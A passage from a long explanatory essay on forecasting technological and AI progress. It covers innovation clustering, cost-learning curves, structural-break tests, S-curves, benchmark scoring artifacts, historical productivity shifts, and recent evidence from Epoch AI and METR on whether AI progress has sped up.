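Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the Waves*, tested the historical record against this kind of randomness. They merged two of the lists, counted each innovation once and used the earliest date whenever the lists disagreed. The resulting series runs from 1764 to 1976. They then used Poisson regression, which fits a Poisson process whose average rate can change over time. That suits small whole-number counts better than a t-test does, and it allows for the upward trend in the lists. Silverberg's earlier work with Lehnert had put the trend at between 0.5% and 1% a year. (Some of it may exist only because compilers know more about recent innovations.)

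Even with a trend in the model, the yearly counts varied more than a Poisson process allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. This can happen when the rate varies at random. If the rate is 0.5 innovations a year in half of all years and 1.5 in the other half, the average is still one a year, but the variance rises from 1 to 1.25.

Silverberg and Verspagen found real clustering, but no regular interval between clusters and no sign that a busy spell makes later years busier. The data supported only the weakest of the several definitions of clustering they tested, and the abstract of *Breaking the Waves* concludes that believers in innovation-driven long waves "have stretched the statistical evidence too far".

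De Groot and Franses disagree in *Cycles in basic innovations* (2005). They analysed the same series and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. However, they chose those lengths by trying 66 and keeping the five that fitted best, which makes the fit look better than it is. By their own figures, the 13-year and 34-year cycles aren't statistically significant. Low points in their combined cycle matched economic low points before about 1850, but after 1883 its high points did. The 61-year cycle peaked in 1941 and bottomed out in 1971, so if it is real, the next low point should come in about 2032.

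Patents offer evidence that doesn't depend on a compiler's list. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, identified the most important American patents since 1840 and found waves of them in the 1880s, in the 1920s and 1930s, and after the 1980s. The last wave broadly fits Kleinknecht's prediction of a revival in the 1980s and 1990s. But one or two groups of technologies account for most of the rise in each wave: electricity and transport in the first, chemicals and electricity in the second, and computers and communications in the third. That looks more like related inventions building on one another than many separate fields maturing together.

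A burst of breakthroughs can also occur without an outside trigger. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which innovators mix radical attempts with incremental ones, and this alone makes breakthroughs cluster in time. The model deals with successive advances of a frontier, so it better explains a run of results in one field than breakthroughs that coincide across several.

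History therefore gives forecasters some reason to expect clusters, but no way to tell when the next one is due.

### The arithmetic of "all at once"

Take five technologies, each with a 20% chance of crossing its threshold by 2030. (The numbers are made up.) If they are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of them cross is

C(5, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(5 − k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* technologies from five. For three technologies this is 10 × 0.008 × 0.64, or 5.12%. It is 0.64% for four and 0.03% for all five. The chance of at least three is the sum, 5.8%.

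Now add a common cause, a single development that raises the chances of all five. Suppose it has a 30% chance of arriving in time, and that each technology's chance is 50% if it does. To keep each technology's overall chance at 20%, the chance without the common cause, *q*, has to satisfy

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × q = 0.2

which makes *q* about 7%.

If the common cause arrives, each of the five technologies independently has a 50% chance of reaching its threshold. The chance that at least three do so is also 50%, which contributes 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, to the total probability. If the common cause doesn't arrive, the chance of three or more is only 0.3%, which adds about 0.2 percentage points. The probability that all five reach their thresholds is 0.3 × (1/32), or about 0.9%, plus a negligible amount from the case without the common cause.

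| Thresholds crossed by 2030 | Independent | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 49% |
| At least three | 5.8% | 15% |
| All five | 0.03% | 0.9% |

The expected number of crossings is one in both columns. The common cause makes both a cluster and no crossings more likely, because the technologies tend to succeed or fail together. Silverberg and Verspagen found the same kind of extra variation in the historical counts, although those counts can't show what produced it.

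More than 98% of the chance of three or more crossings comes from cases in which the common cause arrives. So someone who predicts that several technologies will cross together is in effect predicting that the common cause will arrive, and should spend most of the argument on that. With these numbers, even a forecaster who was certain it would arrive would give all five technologies only a 3% chance of crossing. A common cause can also delay several technologies at once, as a severe recession or a war that cut off the supply of chips would.

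### Forecasting when a cost will cross a threshold

When a threshold is a price, forecasters can estimate a chance like the 20% in that example from past declines in cost.

One method is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It links cost to experience, measured by the total number of units anyone has ever made:

cost = c₁ × x^(−b)

Here *x* is cumulative production, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b). If the cut is 20%, halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings. A technology whose cumulative production doubles every two years therefore halves its cost in about six years, and one whose cumulative production doubles every year does so in about three.

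The alternative to Wright's law is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year regardless of production. If AI made robots more useful, robot sales would rise. Under Wright's law, the extra production would make robots cheaper sooner, but under Moore's law it wouldn't affect their cost.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to choose between using past data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from both laws and finds that they mostly err in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is expected if production usually grows exponentially, because cost then falls exponentially over time under Wright's law, as it does under Moore's.

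Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shocks have a standard deviation of *K*. Because each year starts from the previous year's cost, a shock's effect lasts unless later shocks cancel it. A forecaster who draws a trend line and expects costs to return to it will be too confident about distant years.

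If the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the last bracket comes from the shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, because a small error in the drift grows into a large forecast error further out. More past data reduce the error in the drift, but not the error from future shocks.

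Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, by making over 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years as if from various past dates. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicted. The shocks were correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, and they adjusted the formula to match.

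They then applied it to solar modules, using data up to 2013. The cost had been falling by about 10% a year, with *K* = 0.15 and 33 years of changes to learn from. Putting those values into their adjusted formula gives the following:

| Years ahead | Expected cost (start = 100) | Range for about two-thirds of outcomes | Typical error, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 38 to 97 | 5 |
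| 10 | 37 | 18 to 76 | 7 |
| 17 | 18 | 7 to 51 | 10 |

The last column matters most for claims about 2026–2030. Even for a technology with a long and fairly steady record, the typical error in a five-year forecast equals about five years of progress, the length of the whole period. It isn't much easier to predict when faster-improving technologies will reach a threshold, because they also have bigger shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's fit, a technology whose costs fall five times as fast has shocks about four times as large.

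The same method gives the probability that a technology will have reached a cost threshold by a given date. For a technology with solar's cost record, the chance that its cost will have fallen by at least 59% in five years is about 20%. The chance that its cost will have at least halved is 34% in five years and 66% in ten.

For solar, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, when the price was $0.82 a watt. Their median forecast for 2030 works out to about $0.15. Chinese manufacturers were already selling modules for roughly $0.10 a watt in 2024. That is below the range that should contain about two-thirds of outcomes for 2024, roughly $0.13 to $0.59, but within the 95% range.

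The method can't tell which new technologies will improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Nobody could have known in 1956, when the first commercial nuclear plant opened, that solar power would get more than 2,000 times cheaper and nuclear power would not. Asking experts isn't a reliable alternative, since forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

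### Six technologies, and how far AI could hasten them

The table gives one possible threshold for each of six technologies that often appear in claims about this period. The landmarks are well-known steps towards those thresholds, not the latest results.

| Technology | Threshold | Landmark | How far AI could hasten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum error correction | A machine reliable enough for useful calculations that ordinary computers can't do | In 2024, Google showed that errors fell by about half each time it enlarged its error-correcting code | Partly: AI can help to spot errors and design chips, but engineers still have to build and cool the machines |
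| Fusion | A plant that sells electricity at a competitive price | In December 2022, the US National Ignition Facility got 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light | Partly: AI can help with design and control, but materials need years of testing |
| Driverless taxis | A lower cost per trip than human drivers in most large cities | In October 2020, Waymo opened a service with no one at the wheel to the public in Phoenix | A great deal: driving is itself an AI problem, though cities must still give permission |
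| Humanoid robots | Unsupervised housework at a price that ordinary families can pay | In 2024, Agility Robotics began a paid deployment in a warehouse in Georgia | A great deal, though hands, batteries and factories also have to improve |
| Solar with batteries | Round-the-clock supply for less than a new gas or coal plant | By 2013, solar modules cost about 2,300 times less than in 1956, after inflation | Little: the cost depends mainly on factories, land and grid connections |
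| Gene editing | Affordable treatment of common diseases | In November 2023, Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment, for two inherited blood disorders | Partly: AI can help to design edits, but doctors have to follow patients for years |

Farmer and Lafond studied only one of the six technologies, solar modules. Most of the others have to reach a certain level of performance before their cost matters much, and forecasters can extrapolate little from a short or irregular price history. Winton's decision to leave quantum computing and fusion out of ARK's growth forecast therefore seems fair. He has better grounds for including robots and energy storage, but those two depend on AI to very different degrees.

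AI is the obvious candidate for a common cause, but it would help these technologies unevenly, which weakens the case for a cluster. The earlier example had five technologies with a 20% chance each and a common cause with a 30% chance of arriving. If that cause helps only two of them, raising their chances to 60% and leaving the other three at 20%, the chance that at least three cross their thresholds by 2030 is 7.8%. This is much closer to the 5.8% for independent technologies than to the 15% for a cause that helps all five.

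ARK could answer that AI will soon do more than the table includes, such as running laboratories and designing factories. If AI did speed up physical experiments and construction, the 15% would be a better guide, or even too low. But a forecaster who argues this also assumes that these slower kinds of help will arrive early enough to matter before 2030. A drug trial or power station that begins in 2028 may well not be finished by 2030, however good its design.

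People can also make technologies seem to reach thresholds together by changing what counts as a threshold. Fusion, for example, has at least two reasonable definitions of "ignition". The National Ignition Facility achieved it in August 2021 if the fuel only has to heat itself faster than it loses energy, but in December 2022 if the fuel has to release more energy than the laser delivers. Neither definition counts the electricity used to run the lasers, which was roughly 300 megajoules for the December 2022 shot that produced about three megajoules of fusion energy.

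Other technologies leave similar room for choice. A taxi company can call its service driverless while it avoids difficult streets and keeps remote staff ready to help. Solar modules can meet a price target while a complete solar plant doesn't, because the other parts of the system have not become cheaper as quickly, as Farmer and Lafond note. Even the historians made a similar choice. Kleinknecht had good reasons to replace Mensch's clusters with longer waves, but the change also let innovations outside Mensch's dates count in favour of the theory.

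Choosing thresholds after the fact can have a larger effect than a common cause. Suppose each of the five independent technologies has two possible thresholds, each with a 20% chance of being crossed, and a forecaster claims success if either one is. The chance of success for each technology rises to as much as 36%, and the chance of at least three successes rises from 5.8% to 25%. Two definitions of the same achievement usually overlap, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, anyone who claims in 2030 that three technologies have crossed together should be able to show that the thresholds were written down beforehand.

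## Whether a bend in a trend can be recognised while it happens

Forecasters can't settle whether progress has sped up by setting thresholds in advance, because a change of pace doesn't happen at any particular level. They have to infer it from a noisy series, usually with only a few years of data from the new period. American economists have faced this problem twice since 1970, and each time they took roughly five years to accept that productivity growth had changed. They had reason to be cautious, because several common ways of reading a trend produce false bends, and guarding against those means taking longer to recognise a real one.

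### Choosing the break date after seeing the data

The economist Gregory Chow published a test for a structural break in 1960. In its simplest form, it compares the average of a series before and after a known date. Suppose an AI score rose by an average of g₁ points a month for n₁ months and g₂ points a month for the next n₂, while individual months typically differ from the average by *s* points. The test statistic is

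W = (g₂ − g₁)² / (s²/n₁ + s²/n₂)

If nothing has changed, *W* exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3.84 as the "critical value" (a term unrelated to the critical values of physics) and conclude that there was a break if *W* exceeds it. Suppose the score rose by 1 point a month for 40 months and 1.6 points a month for the next 20, with *s* = 1. Then *W* is 0.36/0.075, or 4.8, which is high enough to conclude that there was a break.

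That conclusion holds only if the analyst picked the date without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the oil shock of 1974 as an example. Economists believe it slowed growth because they saw growth slow afterwards, so they can't use the ordinary test to check. An analyst who looks at a chart and tests the most promising bend has in effect tried every date and kept the best one. In a long series with no break, *W* exceeds 3.84 at some date about 40% of the time, even if the analyst ignores the first and last 15% of the series.

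As a remedy, the econometrician Donald Andrews proposed in 1993 that analysts search openly and demand stronger evidence. The analyst calculates *W* at every possible date and compares the largest value with a higher critical value. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, puts that critical value at 8.68 if only one quantity may have changed and the search leaves out 15% of the series at each end. Searching all but the first and last 5% raises it to 9.71. The 4.8 in the example falls short of both values. A change found by searching has to be about three standard errors in size, compared with about two for a change at a date fixed beforehand.

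Even this higher bar can be too low in a short series. Hansen's lecture notes *Structural Breaks* (2012) test a model of American GDP growth on about 50 years of quarterly data. The standard table gave a 0.8% chance of a result at least this strong if there were no break. In simulated data with no break, such results appeared 10.6% of the time. Many AI series are shorter still, with data on only a few dozen AI models. The table also assumes that the explanatory variables have no trends, so it suits a test on monthly gains better than a test on the slope of a line through the scores.

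Leaving out the ends of the series is a problem for anyone interested in the present, because with six years of monthly data the search can't cover the last eleven months. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) reports simulations of searches that go closer to the end. Leaving out only 5% at each end of a long monthly series raised the rate of false alarms from the intended 5% to 8.6%. Andrews has designed another test, which checks whether the latest observations fit the old pattern unusually badly, but it can also react to data that have become noisier without any change in their average.

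A series may break more than once, and Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method of looking for several breaks together. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that leave the smallest total squared error when each stretch between breaks has its own average. A computer can work out the error for each possible stretch once and then combine the results, which is faster than trying every set of dates. A series of 200 quarters has about 1.3 million possible sets of three dates, but only about 20,000 possible stretches.

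Adding another break always improves the fit, even if the break is not real, so the analyst also needs a rule for when to stop adding them. One approach is to find the strongest break, split the series there, and test each part separately until no part shows a further break. The dates can still be very uncertain. For the possible break in American GDP growth, one method that Hansen tried gave a range from 1979 to 1982, while another gave 1981 to 2011. There may also be no distinct break, because growth can change gradually from one pace to another.

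### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

A forecaster who has correctly established that a series is growing exponentially still can't assume that it will continue. Far below its ceiling, the S-curve y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the first by the second gives

S-curve / exponential = 1 − y/K

So the percentage by which the S-curve falls below its matching exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, for example, it is 10% below the exponential. The table applies this to a quantity that at first doubles every seven months. "Inflection point" here has its mathematical meaning, the point where the curve stops getting steeper.

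| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Months until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 46 |
| 5% | 5% | 30 |
| 10% | 10% | 22 |
| 20% | 20% | 14 |
| 40% | 40% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

If measurements are typically off by 20%, the S-curve's shortfall from the matching exponential reaches twice the typical error only four months before the inflection point. In practice the warning may come even later, because an analyst has to fit the exponential to the data and will get a slightly gentler slope, which hides part of the gap. The gap grows quickly after the inflection point. Over the next 22 months, the S-curve rises from 50% to 90% of its ceiling, while the exponential rises ninefold.

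Forecasters can just as easily see a ceiling that isn't there. An S-curve has one more adjustable number than an exponential, so it can usually fit at least as well, and a few low readings at the end of the data may be enough to put the fitted ceiling just above them. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found an inflection point in June 2025, though they accept that data alone can't rule out continued exponential growth.

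Some trends have a known ceiling. The share of households with a device, for example, can't exceed 100%. Nobody knows of a similar limit on the length of task that an AI can complete. In such cases, the best approach is to fit one curve with a ceiling and one without, write down what each predicts for the next year or two, and see which is closer to the new results.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

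A smooth trend can also look like a jump if the test gives no credit for partial success. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps in a row. If each step independently has a chance *p* of being right, the chance of completing the task is *p*⁵⁰. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% lifts the success rate from about 0.5% to about 60%.

The next table follows an imaginary AI whose error rate halves every year.

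| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Success on the 50-step task | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 8% | 14 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 28% | 27 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 53% | 55 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 73% | 111 |

The error rate improves steadily throughout, as does the last column, which roughly doubles each year and resembles METR's time horizon. But someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that the AI took off in the second year.

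AI researchers argued over this in the early 2020s. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks that small models couldn't do and larger ones could. On a set of arithmetic problems, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then scores rose sharply. Wei and colleagues argued that you couldn't predict performance on such tasks by extending the trend from smaller models, though they recognised that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress.

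In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the choice of scoring method can make steady improvement look sudden. They found that more than 92% of the abilities researchers had called emergent on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two ways of scoring. One required the answer to match exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came, most of the jump turned into a steady rise. They also made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

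Small tests make the problem worse. A model with a 0.5% chance of answering each question correctly has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, which would make it look as though it had no ability.

Later work indicates that a jump in test scores can be both real and predictable. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain point. This happened even with smoother scoring, so the choice of measure doesn't explain every jump. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that they could predict some jumps by giving smaller models extra training on the task in question.

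The pass rate is sometimes more useful than a smooth measure that gives partial credit. A company that needs all 50 steps done correctly gains little from an AI that usually completes ten. For that company, the jump in the pass rate is real, but it isn't evidence that AI research has sped up. The remedy is to report both measures.

### Warning signs studied only in systems that tipped

A phase transition might show signs in advance. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, *Nature*, 2009) reviews the possible signs. The main candidate is "critical slowing down", in which some systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. A lake close to turning from clear to murky, for example, may need longer to clear after a storm.

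A simple model shows what an observer would see:

distance from normal next week = a × distance this week + random shock

With *a* = 0.5, half of each disturbance remains after a week and less than a tenth after four weeks. With *a* = 0.95, it takes 45 weeks to fall below a tenth. As *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, successive readings become more alike (their autocorrelation rises) and their variance becomes almost eight times as large. The variance is s²/(1 − a²), where *s* is the typical size of a shock. An earlier study by several of the same researchers found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate.

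But all eight of those cases did change abruptly. In a 2012 paper, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings called reasoning from such cases a form of the "prosecutor's fallacy". A prosecutor commits it by arguing that because the evidence would be unlikely if the defendant were innocent, the defendant is unlikely to be innocent. Researchers had shown that warning signs are common before transitions, but that doesn't mean a transition is likely when the signs appear.

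Suppose 10 of 100 lakes are approaching a tipping point, and nine of those ten show rising variance. If 27 of the other 90 show it too, a researcher who studies only the lakes that tipped will find that the sign appeared in 90% of them. But a lake with rising variance has only a 25% chance of being close to tipping. (These numbers are made up.)

Boettiger and Hastings found another problem when they simulated systems that weren't approaching a tipping point. Some collapsed anyway, by chance, and when the researchers analysed only those runs, the usual statistics gave too many false alarms. A population that collapses by chance first has to drift far from its normal size, and that drift looks much like slow recovery. They noted that experiments with several copies of the same system avoid the problem, because researchers also see the copies that survive.

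Forecasters can't experiment on the world economy, but if they list what preceded famous take-offs, such as a surge of investment, they can at least count how often the same thing happened without a take-off following.

### How long economists took to notice two breaks

American output per hour grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5% a year in the 1970s, and nearly 3% again in the late 1990s. Economists now usually date the slowdown to 1973 and the recovery to 1995, but neither change was clear at the time.

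*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates that official bodies and forecasters published at the time. In early 1970, the president's Council of Economic Advisers thought productivity would grow by 2.8% a year in the long run. It lowered this to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists needed "five years or so" to appreciate the full size of the slowdown. The delay may have contributed to double-digit inflation. In the conventional account, which Kahn and Rich repeat in *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), officials overestimated how much the economy could produce and kept interest rates too low.

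The recovery took about as long to recognise. The table gives estimates of long-run annual growth in output per hour, in per cent, as they stood at the start of each year.

| Year | Council of Economic Advisers | Congressional Budget Office | Average of professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1999 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
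| 2001 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Part of the reason is that productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. If there is plenty of data from before a break, the number of years needed afterwards is roughly

critical value × (typical yearly variation / size of the change)²

According to Edge and colleagues, the yearly variation was about as large as the changes of the 1970s and 1990s. Economists would therefore have needed about four years of new data to detect a change if they knew its date, and almost nine if they had to search for the date. Five years was quite quick by that standard.

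The early figures were also wrong. In January 1997, the official data showed that productivity had grown by 0.7% in 1996. Two years later, that figure had been revised to 2.5%. Until the revisions, even an excellent statistical test would have found no acceleration. The economist Robert Gordon, a leading sceptic, argued in 2000 that much of the improvement was temporary. Three years later he wrote that new data had refuted him, but that his earlier position had been defensible on the data then available.

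Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces most of the forecasters' behaviour:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

After a permanent change of pace, the estimate from this rule moves 46% of the way to the new pace in five years and 71% in ten. Raising the weight on each new year from 0.115 to about 0.22 would cut the time it takes to move halfway from nearly six years to under three, but a single freak year would then shift the estimate almost twice as far. Any rule for following a noisy trend involves this trade-off between speed and sensitivity to noise.

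By 2001, formal tests could find the break. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied a test that doesn't require the break's date in advance to data on American durable-goods manufacturers. When van Norden reran the test on simulated data with no break, a result as strong as Hansen's appeared about 1% of the time. That is weaker evidence than the 0.16% originally calculated, but it is still good evidence.

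Tests detect large changes in a trend much sooner than small ones. Van Norden simulated Canadian productivity, which had been growing by 1.4% a year, and measured how long a test would need to have an even chance of detecting faster growth. It took less than a year if growth tripled, about six quarters if it doubled, and about five years if it rose by half. These figures are optimistic because he assumed the analyst already knew which date to test. In real Canadian data, strong evidence of a break in 1999 lasted until May 2002, when a revision to GDP removed it entirely.

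Kahn and Rich tried to shorten the delay by looking for a change common to productivity, consumption and workers' pay, which should all eventually grow at the same pace. Combining the three series was enough to establish the acceleration of the 1990s, which productivity data alone couldn't do. They calculated that their method would have detected the acceleration within one quarter of when, in hindsight, it happened. However, they used revised data and set up the model with knowledge of the whole period. The method also produced several false alarms after 1973, mostly during recoveries from recessions.

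The model's later record was worse. Van Norden followed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's published updates. In September 2006, the model gave a probability well under 10% that productivity had been in a slow-growth period in the first quarter of that year. By December 2008, the probability for that quarter was well over 95%, and by March 2010 it was below 60%.

AI progress could be easier to judge than productivity if its trend is steadier or the change is larger. A doubling of pace, which counts as dramatic under Anthropic's safety policy, might be clear within a year or two, but a 50% rise might take longer. If a rise of that size began in 2027 and took five years to establish, nobody could be confident of it until 2032.

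### Committing to a test in advance

The most useful precaution is to choose the metric, the range of dates and the test before the data arrive. A forecaster might write in January 2027 that a certain score will rise at least twice as fast over the next two years as it did over the previous three, and that the comparison will use Chow's test with a critical value of 3.84. Because the date of the possible bend is fixed in advance, the forecaster doesn't have to meet the stricter critical value of 8.68. The forecaster should also decide in advance when to run the test, because someone who repeats a 5% test every quarter and stops at the first success will raise a false alarm much more than 5% of the time.

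In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) built a detector for progress whose acceleration is increasing and tested it on simulated series, not real AI data. It raised false alarms in 5% of cases when noise was low and 15% when it was high. He suggests that analysts register in advance how they will smooth a series, since different choices can create or remove a bend.

The next step is to predict results that played no part in choosing the curve. Hanson did something similar when he tested his growth modes on data only up to 1900. OpenAI did it in real time with GPT-4. Before training finished, the company recorded a prediction of the model's performance on part of a programming test, based on models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power. Its 2023 technical report shows that the prediction was close.

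Forecasters should check several metrics and say beforehand how many must show a bend. If a detector raises false alarms 5% of the time, someone who watches ten independent series has a 40% chance of seeing at least one false alarm and about a 1% chance of seeing three or more. At the 15% rate that Orban found in noisy data, those chances rise to 80% and 18%, so three agreeing series would still be weak evidence.

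AI benchmarks are far from independent, because developers often train the same few models to do well on many of them. Ten benchmarks may therefore provide little more evidence than two or three. Kahn and Rich used consumption, pay and output, which come at least partly from separate records. A comparable check for AI would have to include something other than test scores, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

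## Whether AI progress has sped up

Researchers have reported two speed-ups in AI progress. Epoch AI dates the first to 2024, when companies began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The evidence for this speed-up is public and fairly strong. METR found the second in Anthropic's models since October 2025. It matters more to forecasters who expect a sudden transition, because METR thinks AI itself caused most of it. However, outsiders can check much less of the evidence for it.

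### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI judged its eight candidate curves by how well they predicted later scores, rather than how closely they fitted past ones. It fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date, used it to predict scores over the next six months, and measured the errors. It then added one more model and repeated the process. Suppose three models released at half-yearly intervals score 100, 105 and 110, and the next scores 120. A straight line would have predicted 115, an error of 5, while a curve that bends upwards might have predicted 117, an error of 3.

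The researchers applied this to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast, so the data show both a one-off jump and a structural break.

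Several curves that bend upwards fit nearly as well as two straight lines on individual measures. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but they don't settle the shape of the speed-up, which makes a big difference to forecasts. Two straight lines imply a faster but steady pace, while an exponential or hyperbola fitted to the same scores implies a pace that keeps rising.

Companies have also been releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress even when it isn't. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, partly to guard against this, and the main conclusions held in all of them.

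The study has other weaknesses. The three measures that sped up draw on many of the same models, so they don't confirm the speed-up independently. The researchers also knew that reasoning models had done well before they gave them a separate line, which is a form of choosing the break after seeing the data. They did have a reason to look there, because companies had changed how they trained models. But within a few months, companies both let models use more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when its answers turn out right. Epoch AI can't say how much each change contributed.

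WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies have not concentrated on this kind of work in training, so the speed-up may not extend to it. Alternatively, the speed-up may be real here too but not visible, because the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

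Epoch AI published the study in April 2026. The curve with an adjustable break allows only one break, so it can't show whether progress sped up a second time in late 2025.

### A predicted plateau and the scores that followed

Two months earlier, Ge, Bastani and Bastani had argued that METR's time horizons might be about to level off. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, and its mathematical inflection point is in June 2025. The curve's average error is about five minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, these errors aren't directly comparable, because the S-curve was chosen to minimise errors in minutes and METR's curve to minimise proportional errors. Both figures also measure fit to old data, the test Epoch AI was trying to avoid.

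METR originally estimated time horizons of one and a half to two hours for models released around June 2025. The S-curve is at half its ceiling there, so the ceiling is roughly three to four hours.

Models had passed that ceiling by the time the paper appeared. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12. The second estimate is very rough because METR had few tasks that long, but even the bottom of its 95% interval (5.3 to 66 hours) is above the ceiling.

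Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, which is harder to refute:

time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the paper's fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability was due to pass its own in June 2026. The paper proves that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints can produce growth that looks exponential for a long time and then flattens after the last curve. On this view, past exponential growth depended on a new technique arriving whenever an old one stopped producing gains, and there is no guarantee that another will arrive.

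The model gives a reason to expect slower gains from reasoning after mid-2026. METR's work at Anthropic, which runs to October, is so far evidence against a slowdown, though it uses a different measure. But a missed date doesn't refute the general argument, because its supporters can add another S-curve for each new technique. To make the argument testable, they would have to say in advance which techniques they expect and when the gains from each will level off.

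### Objections to timing AI by the human clock

METR revised its collection of tasks in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new figures, estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, which means they double every 3.6 months instead of every 7.6. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing power. A company can easily give a method ten times as much computing power if the method uses 1% of the total, but not if it already uses half.

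In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected the measure altogether. They argued that the time a job takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. AI can fail at a task that takes a person ten seconds and succeed at one that takes an hour. They also considered the 50% success rate arbitrary.

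The objection is a good reason not to say that AI can do "any five-hour task". It is a weaker objection to the trend, which depends only on longer tasks being harder for AI on average. The choice of a 50% success rate also made little difference to the trend in METR's original study, where the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same rate.

The writer Nathan Witkin has criticised how METR measured human completion times. METR found many of its testers through its own staff's contacts and paid them by the hour, so the recorded times may be unrepresentative or too long. If every recorded time were twice what it should be, every horizon would be too. That would set the trend back by one doubling, or about four months at the recent pace, without changing its slope. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, METR itself recognised that a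 specialist might work up to ten times as fast as its testers. An error of that size would set the trend back by about 13 months.

The error would have to get worse for the long tasks that only recent models can do to create a false acceleration. That could be happening, since the times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured, according to Cotra, who works at METR. Witkin's criticism is therefore most serious for the newest readings, the ones people cite as evidence of a take-off.

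### Inside Anthropic

METR's November assessment drew on evidence that no outside analyst had. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the project, which ran for about eleven weeks until 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

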